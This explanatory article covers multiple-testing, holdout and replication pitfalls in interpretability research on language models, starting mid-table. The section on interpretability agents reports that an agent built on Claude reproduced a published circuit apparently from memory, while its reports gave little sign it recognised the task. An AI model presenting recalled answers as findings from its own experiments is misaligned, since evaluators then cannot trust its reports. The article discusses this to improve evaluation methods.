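| Test every feature on all 2,000 prompts | 97% |

With a fixed number of prompts, splitting loses power. In return, the researcher can choose the 20 features by any rule, including looking at examples and picking those that seem meaningful. The second half also gives an unbiased estimate of the effect. A feature with a true correlation of 0.15 that reaches the top 20 will show, on average, about 0.19 on the first half and 0.15 on the second. The estimates are unbiased only if the researcher reports all 20 results. Features that pass the second test have again been selected partly by chance, so their correlations on the second half would average about 0.18.

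*CogEEGAgent* (2026) measured the benefit of testing on held-out data, using recordings of the brain's electrical activity with shuffled labels, so that every positive result was false. Choosing an analysis on some of the trials and testing it on the rest gave a false positive rate 11.6 percentage points lower than reporting the smallest p-value, and within about 0.1 points of the rate for an analysis fixed in advance.

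### Splitting by template or source

A random split does not guard against a spurious pattern that runs through the whole dataset. Feature 17,491 predicted GPT-2's failures because it responded to the word "keys". It would still predict them on a random held-out half, since both halves would contain prompts about keys. It would fail if the researcher searched on prompts about four of the eight objects and tested on the other four.

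The same goes for templates, topics and sources. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave a model sixteen short reports, some supporting one state (such as "open") and some its opposite, and asked which state had more support. They chose attention heads on this task using three pairs of states and one set of phrasings, then tested the heads on three other pairs and on paraphrases written separately. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, studied networks trained on simulated fluid flow and kept all the frames of a simulation in the same data split, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

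Selection and evaluation batches can also contain the same prompts. In another task, Li and colleagues gave the model long strings of the letters A, B and C. In three of the task's four versions, the letters followed a fixed order, so the prompts were the same in both batches. Li and colleagues point out that such repeats don't measure how the result would vary across prompts.

Splitting by template reduces statistical power more than splitting by prompt. With six templates, each half has only three, and a feature that works on the three held-out templates may still fail on another. Writing more templates helps more than generating more prompts from the existing ones.

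### How a holdout wears out

A holdout protects against chance findings only as long as its results don't influence what the researcher tests on it next. Suppose a researcher scores 100 probes that guess at random on a 500-prompt holdout, discards the half that score below 50%, and combines the remaining 50 by majority vote. The vote will be right about 60% of the time on the same holdout, with a p-value of about four in a million, but only 50% of the time on new prompts. The holdout result stays significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 101 tests, because the correction doesn't account for the researcher using the first 100 results to build the last test.

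Real researchers do this more slowly, by adjusting a method after each disappointing result and trying again. *Regimes* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves an AI agent and accepts a change only if it also helps on held-out questions. In one run, the agent gained 0.18 on the questions used for tuning but only 0.04 on the held-out ones, so most of the gain was overfitting. *Regimes* also notes that using one holdout for a series of dependent decisions can raise the false positive rate.

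The simplest protection is to look at the test data only once. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used 2,000 prompts to rank components, 2,000 to choose the circuit and 1,000, sealed until the choice was final, to test it. In two of Modgil's three studies, the software blocked access to the test data until the written plan was in the public record. Young and Karr's proposal for epidemiology, which keeps the holdout away from the analysts, has the same purpose. A researcher who has already tested on a holdout can often generate a new one.

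### Does an intervention make correction unnecessary?

In an ablation, the researcher changes the feature and leaves the prompt alone, so nothing in the prompt can account for the change in the output. No holdout can rule out the prompt this way. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used ablation to find that feature 17,491 did not cause the failures it predicted.

But chance still inflates the largest of many ablation effects. Suppose removing any one of GPT-2's 144 heads has no effect on a task on average, but typically shifts the output by 0.5, up or down, on a single prompt. With 25 prompts, each head's average effect has a standard error of 0.1, and the largest of the 144 will be about 0.29 in size. On 25 new prompts, the same head's expected effect is zero. A researcher who ablates many candidates and reports the largest effect therefore needs a correction for multiple testing or new prompts, just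 like someone who ranks correlations.

### Fair controls

Removing almost any part of a network can do some damage, so an ablation should also be compared with the removal of random components. Li and colleagues selected eight heads of Pythia-410M using only prompts made of letters, then removed them while the model answered questions about the sixteen reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points from 77.2%. Removing random sets of eight heads, with the same number in each layer as the selected set, lowered it by 0.8 points, and removing heads selected on the reports task itself lowered it by 15.2 points. These figures have no confidence intervals, but because the task and wording were new, the effect of the selected heads is unlikely to be specific to the prompts used to select them.

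Without new prompts, random sets would have been too weak a comparison, because the most damaging of 1,000 random sets will also beat nearly every other random set on the prompts used to pick it. The alternative is to repeat the search on data with no effect to find. Li and colleagues did this 99 times for one version of their letters task, swapping the labels each time, and got p = 0.01, the smallest value that 99 repeats allow. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) reports that, with eight candidate models and no real effect, shuffling the labels without repeating the search gave a false positive 24% of the time, compared with 4% when the search was repeated.

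A feature should be compared with others that are about as active on the same prompts, since any active feature would look important next to inactive controls. Good matches don't always exist. In *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, Richards (2026) wanted to compare a geometric property of planes in a model's activations defined by active features, by a mixture of active and inactive features, or by random directions. The three kinds of plane differed too much in size for a matched comparison, so Richards declared that result undefined rather than adjusting for the difference.

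SAEs need one more precaution. An SAE reproduces an activation h only approximately, as b + Dz, where z lists the feature activations, D holds their directions and b is a constant. If a researcher edits z and puts the SAE's output back into the network, the result mixes the effect of the edit with the damage from the imperfect copy. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, gives a version that avoids this:

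h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where z′ is the edited list. Only the difference enters the network, so an edit that changes nothing has no effect.

Some errors come from testing something other than the claimed circuit. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a circuit's components, not just those the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. An intervention can also fail to run. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) warns that the summary statistics then look the same as if the ablation had run and had no effect, and its software now checks repeatedly that the ablation is switched on.

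### Formal tests for circuits

Formal hypothesis testing of whole circuits largely began with *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), which turns criteria for an ideal circuit into three strict tests and two flexible ones.

| Test | Null hypothesis | A circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Circuit and full model each do better on about half the prompts (within 10 points) | The test does not reject the null |
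| Independence | Without the circuit, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | The test does not reject the null |
| Minimality | Every connection matters more than 90% of random connections added to the circuit | The test does not reject the null for any connection |
| Sufficiency | The circuit resembles the full model more closely than a random circuit does less than 90% of the time | The test rejects the null |
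| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one at most 90% of the time | The test rejects the null |

Shi and colleagues applied these tests to two circuits that programmers had built by hand into small networks and four that researchers had discovered in trained networks. The two artificial circuits passed all three strict tests. The discovered circuits were for repeating an earlier sequence (*induction*), the Mary-and-John task, completing a sentence with a later year, and predicting the next variable name in a Python function's documentation (*docstring*).

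| Test | Induction | Mary and John | Later year | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Size of random circuits it outperforms, as a share of the full model | 30% | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Removal does more damage than removing random connections from outside the circuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
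| Removal does more damage than removing random connections from the whole model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The main text lists the docstring circuit as minimal but the appendix does not, so that result is unclear. The circuits that failed on equivalence failed by a wide margin. The Mary-and-John circuit did better than the full model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 3–10%. About half the connections in the later-year circuit, and a fifth of those in the Mary-and-John circuit, could be removed with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

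The null hypothesis in the strict tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes when the test fails to reject that hypothesis. A small sample therefore makes passing easier. The Bonferroni correction that Shi and colleagues apply across connections usually makes a claim harder to support, but here it also makes passing easier, because a useless connection is harder to detect in a large circuit than in a small one. They say they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real faults. The induction data came from only 40 passages of text, so the induction circuit's pass on the independence test is weaker evidence than the other circuits' failures.

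A circuit passes the flexible tests only if it beats at least 96 of 100 random circuits. It can outperform random circuits that contain 90% of the model because a random circuit that size usually lacks something important. If a random circuit kept each connection with a probability of 90%, it would contain all of a 50-connection circuit only about 0.5% of the time. In the removal test, replacing every activation with one from a corrupted prompt did less damage on the Mary-and-John and later-year tasks than replacing only the circuit's activations. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

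They conclude overall that the discovered circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. That conclusion is fair, but it applies to only one choice of prompts and ablation method per task. They also warn that researchers could p-hack these tests like any others.

Shi and colleagues took each circuit as given and compared it with random circuits, not with circuits found by search. Later work has filled some of the gaps. Li and colleagues extend the tests with a comparison that repeats the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running circuit discovery on randomised networks too, and comparing how faithful the resulting circuits are. Lan and colleagues argue that an audit should check whether each component is necessary, because components can all have large patching effects without all being necessary.

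### Features for "reasoning"

Features can pass any correction for multiple testing and still fail a harder test. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, studied features that seem to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such features by comparing their activation on step-by-step solutions with their activation on ordinary text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues compared 1,000 texts of each kind and kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

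The differences were too large to be due to chance. In the main results, the average difference among the top 100 features was at least 0.675 standard deviations, or about 15 standard errors with samples of that size. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait", "let" and "therefore", so a feature that only detects such words would stand out just as clearly.

Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into ordinary text. This was enough to raise the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects and uses the strongest result from at least six ways of inserting words, which is itself a small search. In the main results, 23% to 66% of the features showed large effects.

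They then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detected and to write two kinds of counterexample: ordinary text that should activate the feature, and paraphrases of the original reasoning that should not. The model had up to ten rounds to find three of each. For instance, a feature might activate on "Let's break down" in a product review but not on a reworded proof. None of the 248 features met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

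This is strong evidence against naming a feature after the contrast used to find it, but weaker evidence that reasoning features don't exist. A determined search might find counterexamples for almost any feature, and the main experiments don't test this on a feature known to be genuine. Ma and colleagues also accept that a model could spread reasoning over many features.

The results of amplifying three of the features are hard to interpret. They describe the effects as minimal or harmful, but accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to as low as 13.6%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the intervention probably broke the model's answers. Amplifying random directions by the same amount would show whether the drop is specific to these features.

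### Committing in advance

*Pre-registration* means recording the hypothesis, the analysis and the rule for judging the result before seeing the data. This limits the search to what the researcher wrote down and makes failed predictions visible. Mahale used pre-registration for the grid of circuit specifications.

Richards predicted that planes defined by active features would show more *holonomy*, a geometric property, than the mixed planes. The active-feature planes showed about 25% less (95% confidence interval 14% to 36%). Without a record of the prediction, it would have been easy to present this result as what the theory had predicted.

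Modgil's first study tested whether a network trained to predict fluid flow organises its activations around physical quantities better than an untrained one. The trained network failed the criteria set in advance, and a network trained on non-physical dynamics did as well or better. In the third study, a control for the shape of the flow appeared in three of five newly trained networks. Modgil had required four, so the verdict was "partially supported". With five networks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The three studies took about 70 hours in total on one consumer graphics card.

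Plans rarely cover everything, and exploring is fine if readers can tell which results came from it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels each analysis as pre-registered, exploratory, or added later with the rule for interpreting it written down first. One pre-registered gain of 6.4 points fell short of its threshold of 8.25, and the paper lists the result as unclear. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) publishes a ledger of all its predictions, with separate columns for those that passed, failed or could not be scored.

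### Other seeds and other models

Researchers can test a claim about one network on new prompts, but to test a claim about networks in general they need other networks, and they have to decide what should recur in them. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so there is no reason to expect head 9 in one network to match head 9 in a copy trained from a different random start.

Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, looked for attention heads in video-generating networks that learn to concentrate on a few frames. They fixed their selection rule using networks with 760 million parameters, then applied it unchanged to networks with 1.03 billion. Controlling the false discovery rate alone kept 226 to 496 of the 448 or 588 heads in each network. Also requiring a minimum effect size reduced this to between 16 and 75.

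Two of the smaller networks, trained from different starting points, shared five selected heads, compared with 0.8 expected by chance. But all five were in the first block of layers, where both networks had many selected heads, and the overlap within that block was no greater than chance. The presence of some specialised heads in the first block replicated, but a paper about any particular head would have described only one training run.

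Matching is harder for circuits because, as Trott points out in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, researchers have no agreed definition of when two models have the "same circuit". Anyone planning a replication should therefore define a match beforehand, for example as the same roles in the same order. Runs that differ only in their seed are also not fully independent tests. *Circuit Condensation* had 96 runs but based its statistics on 32 combinations of task and model, because the three seeds for each combination shared a model and data.

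### When the replicator knows the answer

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to analyse circuits, and often judge an agent by whether it reproduces published results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six published circuits, and it designed and ran experiments to work out what each component does. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments.

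Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it any data, and it listed the heads and their roles from memory. The agent's reports had given little sign that it already knew the circuit, because it had not mentioned recognising the task and its explanations mostly avoided the published terms. For other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

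One test of whether the agent used its evidence mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Accuracy barely changed until the scrambled share passed about 70%, then fell sharply. Memory therefore can't explain all of the agent's accuracy, but below that level the agent may have been either remembering the answer or inferring it from the remaining real results. Renumbering the heads within each layer would be a cleaner test, because the network would behave exactly as before but an agent answering from memory would name the wrong heads.

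The published answers can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the published answers would have scored a point for repeating the old label.

One proposed check needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well groups of heads fit this test, the experts' groups for the Mary-and-John circuit scored 0.21, random groups −0.28 and the agent's groups 0.03 on average. A human who has read the original paper can also steer towards its result, so agreement from a replication is most convincing when the network or task has no published answer.

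### What to report

Readers can judge a search only if they know how it ran. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* gives a cautionary example from its own records. When its selection of ten heads was rebuilt from the procedure in the paper, only three of the ten came back, because the original selection had used a different reference point and an older way of labelling answers. An invented report on a feature search shows the minimum that a reader needs:

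| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidates examined | 98,304 features: 32,768 in each of three layers, including two layers that gave nothing |
| Selection rule | The 20 largest absolute correlations with the label on 500 prompts |
| Null | Removing the feature lowers accuracy no more than removing an equally active feature from the same layer |
| Effect size with interval | 8 percentage points more than the controls (95% interval 5 to 11), with results for the other 19 features in an appendix |
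| Confirmation data | 500 prompts from ten templates that played no part in the search, used once |
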